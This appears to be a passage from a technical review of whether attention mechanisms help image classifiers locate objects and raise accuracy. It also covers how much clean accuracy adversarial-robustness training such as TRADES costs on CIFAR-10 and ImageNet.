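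The second formula expands to ⟨u, ℓᵢ⟩ + ⟨u, g⟩. The second term is the same at every position, so it cancels in the softmax and g has no effect on the weights. The network therefore compares every position in every image with the same learned vector u, which Jetley and colleagues suggest may represent a general concept of "objectness". This formula gave their highest clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, so the benefit there can't come from matching each position to a summary of the particular image.

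The gains were large on VGG, an older convolutional design. Adding attention at two layers raised its clean accuracy from 92.23% to 94.77% on CIFAR-10, from 69.38% to 76.81% on CIFAR-100, and from 65.36% to 73.20% on a set of images of 200 bird species.

However, Jetley and colleagues also changed the network itself. They added two convolutional layers and moved two of the steps that shrink the feature grid to later in the network, which gave the attention layers a higher resolution. When they tested an earlier method, progressive attention, in the same modified VGG, it reached 93.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.65% on CIFAR-100. Most of the improvement over plain VGG therefore didn't depend on their way of scoring positions, and some of it may have come from the modified network.

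The same mechanism reduced a ResNet-164's accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. Jetley and colleagues suggest that a ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry features past some of the layers, may already do a similar job. Squeeze-and-excitation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-164 on both datasets. A gain on VGG is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism will help a stronger network.

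Attention did help the ResNet on some unfamiliar images. Jetley and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained a simple classifier on the features those networks extracted from other image collections. On Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy rose from 49.89% with the plain ResNet to 68.11% with attention. But on STL, which has nearly the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10 and needed no new classifier, the ResNet with attention was slightly less accurate than the plain one. Selecting positions may produce features that transfer well without improving accuracy on the original task.

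### Self-attention and pre-training

CBAM's spatial part computes one attention map for the whole image, whereas self-attention in a vision transformer computes a separate map for each patch. Self-attention comes from language processing, where it can relate each word to any other word in a text. In image classifiers, it gives every layer access to the whole image, while a convolutional filter covers only a small area.

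A transformer repeats the same block many times:

1. Self-attention computes new content for each token.
2. The block adds the result to the token's previous content.
3. A small network processes each token separately, and the block adds that result too.

Most versions include one extra token that doesn't represent a patch. It gathers information from the others, and the final layer uses it to choose the label. A low attention weight limits how much a patch contributes to other tokens within a block, but it doesn't erase the patch, because each block adds to each token's existing content.

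This flexibility takes a lot of computation. With 196 patches, each set of attention weights has 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries, and a block usually computes several sets in parallel. Doubling the height and width of the image would give four times as many patches and sixteen times as many entries.

Vision transformers also depend more on training data than convolutional networks do. Convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A plain transformer has to learn most of this from examples. The original vision transformer, published in 2020, was less accurate than comparable ResNets when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. It overtook them after being trained first on a larger collection of about 300 million images, a step called pre-training. Comparing a pre-trained transformer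 with a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet therefore mixes the effects of attention and data.

DeiT, a later transformer with a more careful training recipe, became competitive with convolutional networks using ImageNet alone. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, borrowed many of the transformers' training methods and design choices and matched transformers of similar size without self-attention. High clean accuracy on ImageNet thus doesn't require self-attention, and the first large transformers led partly because of their data and training.

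### Skipping tokens

Self-attention can give a background patch a low weight, but the network still does computation on it. Token selection avoids that computation by scoring the tokens and processing only those with high scores. Some methods discard the low-scoring tokens for the rest of the network. Other methods let them skip a block and return later, which makes an early mistake less harmful.

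*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the Foveated Dynamic Transformer, which can skip a token in one block and process it in a later one. In every block, a single layer computes a "process" score and a "skip" score for each token, and the higher score determines whether the block processes or skips it. Skipped tokens pass unchanged to the next block, which makes its own selection.

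This yes-or-no decision, like the choice of a glimpse, has no useful gradient. Akkaya and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning by using Gumbel-softmax, which makes random choices but provides an approximate gradient for training. During training, the network computes attention for all tokens and subtracts a very large number from the scores of pairs that include a skipped token. The softmax then gives those pairs almost no weight, which imitates leaving the token out. At test time, the network does leave the token out, which reduces computation.

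With a target of processing half the tokens, the model reached a clean accuracy of 81.9%, against 80.9% for DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT. It used 34.57% fewer multiply-and-add operations. The tests used ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, so these figures aren't comparable with the ImageNet results above. The model also adds convolutions that combine information from neighbouring patches before the selection. These could account for the extra point of accuracy, and the comparison with DeiT-S can't separate their effect from that of skipping tokens. Because both models are transformers, the comparison also doesn't show whether attention gives an advantage over a modern convolutional network.

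The way Akkaya and colleagues enforce the target is more informative about selection itself. They add a penalty to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\bar{g}_\ell - \beta\big)^2$$

Here L is the number of blocks, ḡ is the share of tokens that a block processes, and β is the target share. If β is 0.5 and a block processes 80% of its tokens, that block contributes 0.09 to the sum. Akkaya and colleagues report that without such a constraint, the selection layer tends to keep every token. The classification loss alone evidently did little to make the network discard the background, so in this model selection resulted mainly from the limit on computation.

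## Does the gain on unperturbed images come from locating the object?

Papers on attention often do not separate three claims: attention raises clean accuracy, attention maps fall on the object, and accuracy rises because the maps fall there. In their abstract, Jetley and colleagues infer the third claim from the second, using the word "consequently". But the first two claims can be true while the third is false. For example, a module might raise accuracy by adding parameters, while its map falls on the object only because objects have more edges and texture than their backgrounds.

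Comparing maps with objects can test the second claim. Testing the third requires intervening, for example by changing the background, telling the classifier where the object is, or replacing the attention weights, and then measuring accuracy.

### Do attention maps fall on the object?

The match between map and object depends heavily on the training method. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO, which trains a vision transformer without labels by making its outputs agree for different crops of the same photograph. They took the last layer's attention map for the class token, the extra token that normally determines the label, and kept the patches with the most attention, up to 60% of the total weight. They compared this area with hand-drawn object masks from the PASCAL VOC photograph collection, using Jaccard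 similarity, the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover together.

DINO's maps scored 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same design trained with labels and 22.0% for a random baseline. These scores are for the best of the maps the layer computes in parallel, so a typical map would score lower.

Clean accuracy didn't follow the same order. The network trained with labels reached 79.8% on ImageNet, while a simple classifier on DINO's fixed features reached 77.0%. A network can therefore classify well even if its last attention map matches the object little better than chance. After further training with labels, the DINO network reached 81.5%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training. Better localisation could explain that gain, but so could any other effect of pre-training on the features.

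The last layer may also be the wrong one to measure. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the comparison at every layer, using a different set of object masks. In the later layers, networks trained with labels or captions matched the objects much less closely than self-supervised networks did, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers.

### Bright patches in the background

Some attention maps have bright spots on empty sky or plain walls. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots in DINOv2, DINO's successor, to about 2% of the tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens appeared where a patch closely resembled its neighbours and so added little information.

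To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one token at a time. The classifiers predicted a token's position with 22.8% accuracy from long tokens and 41.7% from normal ones. But long tokens were much better for identifying what the whole photograph showed. On a collection of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79.1% with a long token and 17.1% with a normal one. They concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. High attention on a patch of sky can therefore give the classifier information about the aeroplane.

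Their remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't represent any patch and can hold this information instead. The bright spots disappeared. Darcet and colleagues then ran LOST, a method that finds objects from a network's features without labels, on networks with and without registers:

| Network | Object discovery, without → with registers | ImageNet accuracy, without → with registers |
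|---|---:|---:|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 84.7% → 84.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 78.2% → 78.1% |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 84.3% → 84.8% |

The DeiT-III result is the most useful because object discovery more than doubled while clean accuracy didn't change. Clean accuracy should have risen if it depended strongly on how clearly the final features separate the object from the background.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that DINOv2 networks are 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate with registers. They also found bright patches in one network's attention maps whose vectors weren't unusually long, so not every bright background patch has the same cause. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified specific neurons that produce the long vectors and removed the effect by editing those neurons' activations,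 without retraining.

### Why a map can look right and still mislead

The registers work shows that attention maps are hard to interpret partly because, by the later layers, a token no longer represents only its own patch. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that each layer mixes information between tokens, and that shortcut connections carry information past the attention weights. A model whose map is centred on a boat might therefore be getting information about the water from tokens at the boat's position.

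Attention maps also show only the weights, while the output is a sum of weights multiplied by values. Suppose the object has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 for some feature, while the background has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The object contributes 0.08 and the background 0.40, so most of the output would come from the background even though the map shows attention mostly on the object.

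Removing patches gives a more direct measure. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) ranked an image's 196 patches by importance and blanked them out one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. With a good ranking, performance falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers, scored 0.27, and the best method scored 0.38. On a set of PASCAL VOC images with two classes, the scores were 0.15 and 0.46. Attention weights thus give some information about what the decision depended on, but other methods give considerably more.

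### What is the background worth?

Backgrounds carry information about the class. Suppose a classifier has to tell boats from trucks, which are equally common, and that water appears in 90% of boat photographs and 5% of truck photographs. (I made these numbers up, and I assume that the background and the object's shape are independent once the class is known.)

A photograph shows a blurred object surrounded by water. Judging by shape alone, the object is twice as likely to be a truck as a boat. But water is 18 times as common in boat photographs as in truck photographs, so the odds of a boat rise from 1:2 to 9:1. A classifier that ignored the background would choose "truck" and would usually be wrong on photographs like this one.

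Another photograph shows a boat on a trailer, with no water. The object's shape alone makes a boat five times as likely as a truck. But only 10% of boat photographs lack water, compared with 95% of truck photographs, which reduces the odds of a boat from 5:1 to about 0.53:1. A classifier that uses the background therefore wrongly chooses truck, while one that uses only the object correctly chooses boat.

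A standard test set contains many more boats on water than boats on trailers. A rule that checked only for water would label 92.5% of these photographs correctly, but only 50% if someone pasted the boats and trucks onto random backgrounds. Ignoring the background can therefore lower clean accuracy on a standard test set and raise accuracy when backgrounds change. The glimpse models' success on cluttered digits doesn't contradict this, because the clutter consisted of random fragments that gave no clue to the digit.

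### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured this effect on photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a randomly chosen one. Both versions contain the same objects and similar editing flaws, such as rough edges, so comparing them isolates the effect of the background's class.

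Xiao and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on all of them. These are three of the networks:

| Training images | Tested on original images | Tested on same-class backgrounds | Tested on random backgrounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.01% | 74.40% | 51.36% |
| Random backgrounds | 73.23% | 71.33% | 71.53% |

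Replacing same-class backgrounds with random ones cut the accuracy of the network trained on original images by 20 points, even though the object was still there. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40% to 50% accuracy on the original images, where guessing would give 11%.

It is harder to tell from the table how much accuracy a network loses by ignoring backgrounds. The network trained on random backgrounds was 12.7 points less accurate on original images than the one trained on original images. However, the network trained on same-class backgrounds also did poorly on original images, at 75.01%, although its training backgrounds did indicate the class. The random-background network was only 1.8 points less accurate than the same-class network on original images, and it was 20.2 points more accurate on random backgrounds.

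I think most of the 12.7 points therefore comes from training on edited images. Some of it may come from lost background information, because a background from the same class can be wrong for the particular object. Ducks and owls are both in the class "bird", for example, but they usually appear in different places. The true loss is probably between 1.8 and 12.7 points.

Xiao and colleagues also compared predictions image by image. On ordinary photographs, backgrounds helped far more often than they hurt. The network trained on original images classified about 35% of the test images correctly only with their original backgrounds, though the editing flaws probably inflate this figure. The original background caused a mistake that the network avoided with a random background in only about 3% of cases.

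Among five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, the most accurate was better than the least accurate at using the background and also less easily misled by it. It labelled 20.6% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 15.7% for the least accurate. When same-class backgrounds were replaced with random ones, it lost 7.8 points of accuracy, while the least accurate lost 13.6.

These experiments tested standard convolutional networks and didn't compare networks with and without attention modules. They show what a classifier could gain or lose by concentrating on the object, but they can't show that attention makes it concentrate there. Some defences against adversarial examples also use foreground masks, but the relevant measure for them is robust accuracy.

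### Supplying the region from human gaze

If poor localisation limits accuracy, telling the classifier where people look should help. In *Gaze-Guided Learning*, Li, Xue and Su (2025) enlarged all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and recorded the eye movements of 20 people looking at them. They converted each recording into a sequence of 176 points. A separate network turned the sequence into a vector, and another layer combined that vector with the image classifier's features.

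Accuracy rose for every classifier they tried:

| Classifier | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---:|---:|
| ViT | 81.18% | 84.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.97% | 81.78% |
| RegNetY | 76.58% | 82.38% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 79.46% | 85.90% |
| MambaOut | 83.28% | 84.01% |

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to better localisation, but their design leaves other explanations open. The classifier received gaze data for the test images too, which an ordinary classifier lacks. People may move their eyes differently when looking at a horse than at a ship, in which case the gaze sequence could reveal the class without directing the classifier to any region. Giving each image the gaze recording of another image from the same class would test this, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

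The gaze vector also doesn't weight the patches. When Li and colleagues added cross-attention, which links the gaze data to individual image tokens, the ViT's accuracy fell from 84.20% to 83.54%. They suggest the gaze points are too sparse and too weakly aligned with the tokens. If the benefit came from locating the object, I would expect a closer link between gaze and patches to help.

The baselines were also weak. Caron and colleagues' small vision transformer, trained with labels on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, reached 99.0% on CIFAR-10. A gain from 81% to 84% may be weak evidence that a classifier that already works well would improve.

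*Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (2019) comes closer to the third claim because it intervenes on the attention map itself. It fine-tunes a network using maps that people edited and reports accuracy gains of 4% to 7% for networks trained from scratch. This suggests that better maps can help. But ordinary attention modules learn from labels alone, so the result doesn't show that these modules improve accuracy in the same way.

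### Replacing learned attention with uniform or random weights

Objects appear in different places in different images, so an attention module can select the object only if its weights change with the image. Replacing learned attention with fixed weights removes that ability and leaves the rest of the network in place.

*Do You Even Need Attention?* (Melas-Kyriazi, 2021) replaced each attention layer in a vision transformer with a layer that combines the patches using the same learned weights for every image. The network reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.9% for the original vision transformer and 79.9% for DeiT. Attention added 3 to 5 points, but the network kept most of its accuracy without it.

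Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, went further and replaced attention with pooling, a plain average that has nothing to learn. Their network was more accurate than DeiT, and they credited the transformer's overall structure rather than its attention. A follow-up by Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, compared three replacements in networks of the same size:

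| Parameters | No mixing of tokens | Fixed random weights | Pooling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| about 12 million | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| about 73 million | 80.4% | 81.4% | 82.6% |

The random weights were nearly even, because the code draws a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of tokens and applies a softmax. Within a row, no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another, so the weights can't concentrate on an object even by chance. Even with "no mixing", these networks still combine neighbouring positions through the convolutions that shrink the feature grid.

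High clean accuracy evidently doesn't require weights that follow the object. Learned attention can still be useful, though. The most accurate network in the follow-up, which reached 85.5%, used convolutions in its first two stages and self-attention in its last two.

Learned attention is often quite even anyway. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022) measured the entropy of attention maps, which is 0 when all the weight is on one token and about 5.3 when 197 tokens share it equally. Typical values were as high as 4.4, which is the entropy of an equal split among about 81 tokens. The same work then added uniform attention to a small vision transformer by averaging each token xᵢ with the mean of all N tokens:

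$$x_i' = \frac{1}{2}\left(x_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j\right)$$

This raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.9% to 80.5%. Squeeze-and-excitation reached 80.3%, and replacing one learned attention map in each layer with uniform attention gave 80.1%. In the larger ViT-B, adding the average raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Even where the weights do depend on the image, choosing them separately for each patch may not matter. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) removed the comparison between queries and keys from the last four of a transformer's twelve blocks, so every patch in those blocks used the same set of weights. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

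### What else could raise clean accuracy?

The simplest alternative explanation is added capacity, since most attention modules bring extra parameters. It explains part of the gain in some networks, as the control for squeeze-and-excitation showed, but probably not all of it. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back* added either one more attention layer or one more feed-forward layer to an eight-layer transformer. The two additions needed almost the same number of parameters and amount of computation, but the attention layer gave higher accuracy. The uniform average also helped, without adding any parameters.

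Easier optimisation could explain why such a simple average helps. For a row of attention weights a₁ to a_N, the same work measured how strongly the weights react to a change in the scores:

$$\lambda\Big(1 - \sum_{j} a_j^2\Big)$$

where λ is a scaling factor. The result is 0 when one token has all the weight and is largest when all the weights are equal. Even attention is therefore unstable during training, because a small update can upset it. If the network receives the average for free, it no longer has to learn it. The learned maps did become less even after the average was added, which fits this explanation.

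Attention also gives each patch access to a wider context. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) changed a pre-trained vision transformer so that the class token could still collect information from every patch, but the patches couldn't exchange information. After further training, the changed model reached 69.84% on ImageNet, compared with 84.84% for a version with full self-attention. The class token could still have selected the object, so selection alone wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. Part of the loss may be due to the starting weights, which came from a network with full self-attention. The value of context would also help explain why the Foveated Dynamic Transformer has its highest clean accuracy when it selects every token, including those in the background.

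## How much clean accuracy do robustness defences cost?

On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained classifiers have about 4 points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones. On ImageNet the gap is about 12 points, even though the usual perturbation budget is half as large. In the table below, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

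| Images | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Best published result (2020) | ordinary | 99.50% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | adversarial | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet | CoCa (2022) | ordinary | 91.00% | not reported |
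| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L (2023) | adversarial | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The two ordinary records come from *VanillaBench*, which compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones in July 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for ViT-L/2, a vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The remaining CIFAR-10 rows come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, and the remaining ImageNet rows come from the tables Croce and colleagues publish with it, as of May 2026. Neither list has an entry newer than 2024.

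The top three ImageNet entries all use Swin-L, a vision transformer that computes self-attention within small windows of the image. ConvNeXt-L, which has no self-attention, is close behind with 78.02% clean and 58.48% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the leaders are WideResNets, which are residual networks with extra channels. The highest-placed vision transformer, XCiT-L12, ranks only 44th, with 91.73% clean and 57.58% robust accuracy. Some convolutional entries do contain channel attention, such as fourth-placed RaWideResNet, which includes squeeze-and-excitation modules. ViT-L/2 would rank first based on an AutoAttack evaluation that Wu and colleagues ran themselves, but the leaderboard doesn't list it.

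The gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and the record holders overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the record holders also differ in architecture and training data. One record holder, CoCa, was trained on billions of images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* used no additional data. *VanillaBench* therefore also compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. In that comparison, the average gap is 7.6 percentage points instead of 12.0 on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 instead of 17.9 on ImageNet.

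These matched gaps are probably too small. For many ImageNet architectures, *VanillaBench* takes the ordinary accuracy from the original training recipe, although newer recipes do better. Many of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on millions of generated images that their ordinary counterparts lacked. The ImageNet tables allow a direct comparison for one widely used network, ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy is 76.52% after ordinary training and 64.02% after adversarial training in 2020, which gave it 34.96% robust accuracy.

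### The cost grows with the budget

A defender can choose how much clean accuracy to give up, for example by changing the perturbation budget used in training. With a budget of zero, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. As the budget grows, the network has to keep its label constant over a larger region around each image, which makes similar classes harder to distinguish.

RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ norm of about 1.74, so the ℓ₂ limit allows much less total change. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 for 2,000 epochs (nominal passes through the training data) under each limit. It reached 96.82% clean accuracy under the ℓ₂ limit and 94.75% under the 8/255 limit. On RobustBench, a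 WideResNet-70-16 trained with generated images also has higher clean accuracy under the ℓ₂ limit, at 95.54% compared with 93.25%.

Larger perturbation budgets also yield less robustness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an 18-layer residual network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

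The perturbation budget doesn't have to be the same for every training image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images whose predicted class an attack could change with less than a tenth of the budget. When they cut the perturbations for these images to a tenth of the budget, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. Reducing the perturbations for all the other images badly damaged robustness. Some of the clean accuracy usually lost in adversarial training is therefore lost for little robustness in return, because the loss comes from perturbing images that the network can barely classify anyway.

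### TRADES

TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns the balance between the two accuracies into a number that the defender sets. It starts from a way of splitting robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of images the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share it gets right but an attacker can make it misclassify within the budget. These images lie close to a decision boundary, where the network's label changes. Boundary error equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

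The WideResNet-94-16 at the top of RobustBench has a robust error of 26.29%, made up of 6.32% natural error (clean images it misclassifies) and 19.97% boundary error (correct answers an attacker can flip). ViT-L/2 has a robust error of 25.03%, made up of 4.24% natural error and 20.79% boundary error. The transformer's lead in robust accuracy thus comes entirely from making fewer mistakes on clean images, since an attacker can flip slightly more of its correct answers.

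TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by β, is the largest change in the prediction that an attacker can cause. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training has no such weight because it trains only on perturbed images.

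Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the correct one a probability of 0.80 on a clean image and 0.40 after an attack. Network B gives it 0.65 and 0.55. The first term is 0.22 for A and 0.43 for B, and the divergence is 0.33 for A and 0.02 for B. With β = 0.5, the total is 0.39 for A and 0.44 for B, so training favours A, which misclassifies the attacked image. With β = 6, the totals are 2.23 and 0.55, so training favours B, which classifies both images correctly.

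The second term doesn't use the correct label, so a network that gave every image the same answer would bring this term to zero. A high β can therefore reduce clean accuracy, because it puts more weight on predictions staying the same, whether or not they are right.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of β on ViT-B/2, a smaller version of their transformer, using CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column follows from the other two:

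| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 23.99% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.04% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 23.01% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 22.41% |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 22.38% |

Raising β reduced boundary error by 1.6 points overall but increased natural error by 2.1 points, so robust accuracy ended up slightly lower. Moving from β = 2 to β = 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and added nine correct labels among 10,000 attacked images, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. For this network, β = 2 looks like the better choice, and even lower values might do just as well.

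The best value of β depends on the network. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which WideResNets had their highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at β = 5. Reusing one architecture's value for another can therefore needlessly lower clean accuracy.

### What has reduced the cost over time?

Clean and robust accuracy have both improved since 2018. On RobustBench, the network from Mądry's group is now 6.5 points behind the leader in clean accuracy and 29.7 points behind in robust accuracy. The trade-off curve must have shifted, because moving along a fixed curve would have raised one accuracy and lowered the other.

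More training data can raise both clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists two versions of a WideResNet-70-16 from 2020. The version trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy, while the version trained with extra photographs reached 91.10% and 65.87%.

Generated images can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues used 50 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. They trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40-step PGD, which takes less computation than AutoAttack. With real images only, clean accuracy was 77.16% and robust accuracy was 56.85%. When a fifth of the images were generated, clean accuracy rose to 91.28% and robust accuracy to 66.73%. When nine tenths were generated, they rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

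Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. A large transformer that sees the same 50,000 images a thousand times will memorise many of them, and Wu and colleagues didn't stop training early to prevent this. But WideResNets on the leaderboard show a similar pattern. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million generated images had 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy. In 2023, the same architecture reached 93.25% and 70.69% with half as many images from a better generator, so the quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number.

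Larger networks improve robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. RobustBench lists three networks from the same 2021 work, each trained with 100 million generated images. The smallest, an 18-layer residual network, had 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. WideResNet-28-10 had 87.50% and 63.38%, and WideResNet-70-16 had 88.74% and 66.10%. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 7.6.

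Longer training raised both clean and robust accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments. ViT-L/2 went from 94.75% clean and 72.17% robust after 2,000 epochs to 95.76% and 74.97% after 10,000. At their reported speed, 10,000 epochs would take about 43 hours even on a large cluster of Google's TPU accelerators, assuming an epoch means 50,000 images.

Pre-training on other images can also help. A 2019 WideResNet-28-10 pre-trained this way had 87.11% clean accuracy, almost exactly the same as the network from Mądry's group, but its robust accuracy was nearly 11 points higher, at 54.92%.

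However, pre-training doesn't replace the rest of the recipe. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained an ImageNet-pre-trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs on a single graphics card. The model reached 85.04% clean accuracy and 43.60% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, a network of similar size with smaller patches, was trained for 2,000 epochs with generated images and reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% robust accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack. A new method compared only with the shorter recipe may show a large improvement, even if it would add little to the better one.

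### Recipes for robust vision transformers on ImageNet

The early adversarially trained transformers on ImageNet were far less robust than recent ones. Croce and colleagues' tables give these figures at 4/255, as of May 2026, with two convolutional networks at the end for comparison:

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B | 2022 | 68.38% | 34.40% |
| Swin-B | 2022 | 74.66% | 38.30% |
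| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 2023 | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| Swin-B | 2023 | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 2023 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The two Swin-B models in the table have the same architecture but were trained differently, and their robust accuracies differ by 17.9 points. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, both from the same 2023 study, differ by only 1.1 points in robust accuracy and 0.9 in clean accuracy. Training has evidently mattered far more than the choice between self-attention and convolution.

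Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) describe the training recipe behind that Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The attack takes only three PGD steps per batch to limit computation. Training lasts 300 epochs, with a gradually falling learning rate and strong augmentation (random changes to the images). Their ViT-B/16 followed the same recipe and reached 74.7% clean and 49.7% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. Their ResNet-101 reached 71.0% and 42.2%, but its training schedule was shorter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention.

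The ViT-B with a convolutional stem combines long training and heavy augmentation with a change to the network. A plain vision transformer turns each patch into a token in a single step. The stem replaces that step with a few convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels before self-attention begins. The Swin-L that leads the ImageNet table, with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy, instead adds a pre-training stage in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

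The largest recipe uses far more images than ImageNet's 1.3 million. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained ViT-g, a very large vision transformer, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. ViT-g beat the previous record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% in the table above, ViT-g reached about 71%. Croce and colleagues' tables don't include ViT-g.

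### Preprocessing and randomised smoothing

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and alter the image before classification, for instance by removing noise or reducing the number of colours. This too lowers clean accuracy somewhat, because it also removes genuine detail. Wang, Ye and colleagues note that most such defences failed once researchers tried adaptive attacks.

Colour reduction shows why. Suppose a defence rounds the 256 possible colour values to 8 levels, each 32 values wide. If the values are evenly spread, an attacker who raises a value by 8 changes its level in only a quarter of cases. But in those cases the rounded value jumps by 32, so the average change is still 8. The rounding also hides the gradient, since a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. An adaptive attacker can get round this by applying the rounding but computing the gradient as if there were none.

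Because of gradient masking, RobustBench doesn't accept defences that use randomness, run an optimisation procedure for each image, or generally have zero gradients. Croce and colleagues make an exception for defences with a provable guarantee.

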